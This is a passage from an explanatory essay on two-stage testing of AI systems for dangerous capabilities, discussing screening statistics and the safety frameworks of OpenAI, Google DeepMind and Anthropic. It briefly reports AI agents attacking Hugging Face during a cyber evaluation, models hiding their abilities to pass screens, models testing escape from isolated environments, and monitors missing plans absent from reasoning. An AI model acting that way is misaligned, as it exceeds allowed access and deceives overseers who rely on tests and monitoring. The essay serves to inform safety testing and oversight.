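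A tester who only wants to detect danger may have an easier job. The most useful questions then separate systems just below the danger point from systems just past it. If the danger point doesn't move, the same questions can keep working as the best models improve, as long as the questions stay secret.

### Seven trials instead of 20

In two-stage testing, every system takes a cheap test, and only the systems it flags go on to a costly trial. Hospitals similarly screen women with mammograms and offer a biopsy only to those with suspicious results.

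Here is an invented example. A tester sees 20 new systems a year, 2 of which are past the danger point. The cheap test flags 95% of the dangerous systems and, wrongly, 30% of the safe ones. If the costly trial is always right, the results depend on the cheap test as follows:

| Average per year | Cheap test catches 95% | Cheap test catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems sent to trial | 1.9 | 1.2 |
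| Safe systems sent to trial | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Total costly trials | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Dangerous systems missed | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With the better test, the tester runs about 7 trials instead of 20 and misses one dangerous system every ten years, compared with eight every ten years with the worse test.

Two-stage testing costs less with the worse test, so a manager who looked only at the budget would choose it, even though it misses eight times as many dangerous systems. If the cheap test costs $50,000 per system and the trial costs $1 million, running the trial on all 20 systems would cost $20 million. Two-stage testing would cost $8.3 million with the better test and $7.6 million with the worse one.

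Finding out how reliably the cheap test catches dangerous systems would take a long time. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of them, the tester would have to see it catch 59 in a row. If two dangerous systems appeared each year, that would take about 30 years, and every system would also have to go through the costly test to establish whether it was dangerous.

A quicker check is to send a few unflagged systems to the trial. The worse test leaves an average of 13.4 systems unflagged each year, of which 0.8 are dangerous. Picking two of these 13.4 at random would find a dangerous system only about once in eight years. Picking the two that came closest to being flagged should work better, unless a dangerous system scored low because it was hiding its ability.

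The tester could also flag systems at a lower score. If this raised the worse test's catch rate back to 95% but made it flag 60% of the safe systems, the tester would run 12.7 trials a year, still well below 20.

Costly trials can also miss things, as the small biology trial may have done. If a costly trial detected only 36% of the dangerous systems sent to it, the tester would miss 1.3 of the 2 each year, even with the better cheap test. So the second test needs to be more accurate, not just more expensive or realistic.

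### OpenAI's two stages

AI companies already use something like this to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The closest match is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI first runs automated "Scalable Evaluations" on covered models. For each evaluation, it sets in advance a score that indicates the model "may have reached a capability threshold".

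If a model stays below those scores, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may take no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "Deep Dive", such as an attempt by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities or a study in a biology laboratory. The group bases its decision on all the evidence rather than automatically on a score.

OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous systems that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged systems that are dangerous. The better test in the example has a recall of 95% and a precision of 26% (1.9 out of 7.3). In its framework, OpenAI sets no target for either, but it treats any single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, because users may later find better tools or prompts.

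Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold must have them even during development. If OpenAI hasn't yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs, it must "halt further development".

Astra went through both stages. In August 2026, based on internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability. It then ran more tests and announced the Critical rating 25 days later in *Path to Astra*. A trial with beginners in a physical laboratory would have taken far longer.

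The framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite had begun.

### Acting before the threshold

Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines a Critical Capability Level as one where a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, added earlier warning levels in some areas, called Tracked Capability Levels, to help the company find less extreme risks sooner.

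Before releasing a model that has reached a relevant critical capability level (CCL), Google DeepMind reviews a detailed argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it also does this before large-scale internal use. Flynn and colleagues say that the company applies some protections "before specific CCL thresholds are reached".

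How far below the danger point a company should act depends on how accurate its tests are, how fast scores are rising and how long it needs to prepare. A simple rule would be:

trigger score = danger point − measurement error − monthly rise × (months between tests + months to prepare)

Suppose the danger point is a score of 70, the test can be wrong by 5 points, and scores rise by 2 points a month. If the company tests every three months and needs three months to prepare, it should start preparing at 53. If it tests every six months, it should start at 47. These figures are invented, and the rule fails if scores suddenly jump.

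Anthropic has found such margins hard to calculate. Its first safety policy, from 2023, mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", meant to cover models up to about six times the scale of the one tested. According to the October 2024 entry in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer. Staff couldn't predict it with confidence using their existing methods, so they relied on observation and rough estimates. In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

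According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place before a model reached the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety plans and risk reports. In April it clarified that it can pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that doubles "the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities". It replaced an earlier threshold for AI research. In February, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to say confidently that a model had not crossed the earlier threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In effect, Anthropic could no longer clear these models at the first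 stage, so all of them went on to the second.

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met the doubling threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which says the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A document published a day earlier says that Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, meets the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time than waiting for a test result, but outsiders can't check a forecast about models that don't exist yet.

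Outsiders saw some of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't prove that the threshold has been met, because the policy uses progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline and AI may have caused only part of the increase. Anthropic also removed a lot from the published report, partly to avoid showing competitors how to speed up.

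### A very cheap trigger

OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company whose model was about to pass a limit would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the leaders want to base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests.

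Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability of 1 in 8 on average (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 8. A better model might average 1 in 4, for a perplexity of 4. The test is very cheap because it needs only text that the model hasn't seen, with no graders, volunteers or robots.

Perplexity also has weaknesses as a trigger. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is probably hard partly because companies divide text into pieces of different sizes, and smaller pieces are easier to predict. Missing the improvements from reasoning is more serious for a warning, because a model could become much better at hacking by reasoning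 for longer while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI published its own models' figures, but outsiders can't verify them.

Perplexity might still be useful for deciding when to run better tests. A company could repeat its cyber and biology tests whenever perplexity fell by a set amount during training, and whenever the company changed how the model reasons or which tools the model can use.

### Tests that need a locked door

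A decision about release can't prevent harm that a model does during training or testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, before anyone had decided whether to release them. A test may therefore need its own safeguards, especially if it gives a model realistic tools and a difficult goal.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning before continuing it.

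Staged release allows later tests to be more realistic. Employees who use a model in their ordinary work can find problems that laboratory tests missed, while fewer people are at risk than after a public release. But they are less likely to find rare problems. If a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks, and employees give it 10,000, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

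Monitoring continues after each stage. OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal ones where they can use tools. According to Constantin, the company's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing. Monitoring can catch a dangerous model that passed both kinds of test, but usually only after it has started to misbehave. It also works less well if a model's plans don't appear in its reasoning.

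Incident reports come later still, but they can improve the cheap test, because each one may identify a system that the test missed. The tester can then check that system's old scores to see whether a lower pass mark or a different question would have flagged it. This works only if companies report incidents along with the test results that came before them.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Neither step seems to have followed from a failed test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the decisions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay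 and the company wanted to meet a higher standard first.

Mathur also describes the law Amodei wants. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Regulators could block its release or further training if they judged the risk unacceptable. Under the current frameworks, the company decides whether a costly test is necessary, even though it loses money from the delay, so there is a good case for letting somebody else decide.

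### Which kind of test should come first?

Burnell and colleagues see cognitive tests, which measure mental abilities, as complementary to tests of finished systems on real tasks. They write that cognitive tests are "not a substitute for applied, end-to-end evaluations" when a company is about to use a system for a specific purpose. Applied tests can guide the decision whether to use the system and help predict economic effects, while cognitive tests can help explain why a system failed and how to improve it.

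Cheap tests may be useful after costly ones as well as before. The Stockholm café's losses show that something is wrong but don't identify the cause. A memory test could show whether the agent forgets its old orders, and a planning test could show whether it orders too late even when it remembers them. The agent's developers could then fix the fault before risking another year's rent.

Mondal and Bhardwaj would put real-world usefulness at the centre instead. They define a system's utility as the change in what a person can do because of it:

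utility = ability after using the system − ability before using it

They measure several abilities separately, for each group of users and over time. Suppose junior programmers can fix 60% of bugs on their own and 80% with an AI assistant, but only 55% on their own after six months of using it. The assistant immediately raises their success rate by 20 percentage points, but its lasting effect is to lower their unaided rate by 5 points. An ordinary benchmark of the assistant alone would not measure either effect.

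In addition to long studies, Mondal and Bhardwaj propose simulated users and cheaper measures suited to particular people and goals. These are effectively laboratory tests, and researchers would need to check the results against real users from time to time.

Utility is a sensible standard for a school or an employer that can stop using a disappointing product, but a poor one for detecting danger. A system that broke into hospital computers might be useful only to a criminal, and the break-ins would continue throughout six months of careful measurement. This is why Jilk objected to waiting for real-world proof.

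Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may get stuck with measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

Two-stage testing eases the dilemma because the response can differ between stages. A flag from the cheap test could lead to a temporary restriction, such as delaying the model's release or limiting who can use it. A government could reserve permanent or expensive measures for systems that the costly trial confirms are dangerous. In the example, about three-quarters of the flagged systems are safe, so a permanent ban on all of them would be hard to defend, but a short delay might not be.

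If each costly trial takes three months, the 5.4 false alarms a year would still delay safe systems by a total of about 16 months. A faster trial would reduce this delay, and so would a cheap test that raised fewer false alarms without missing more dangerous systems.
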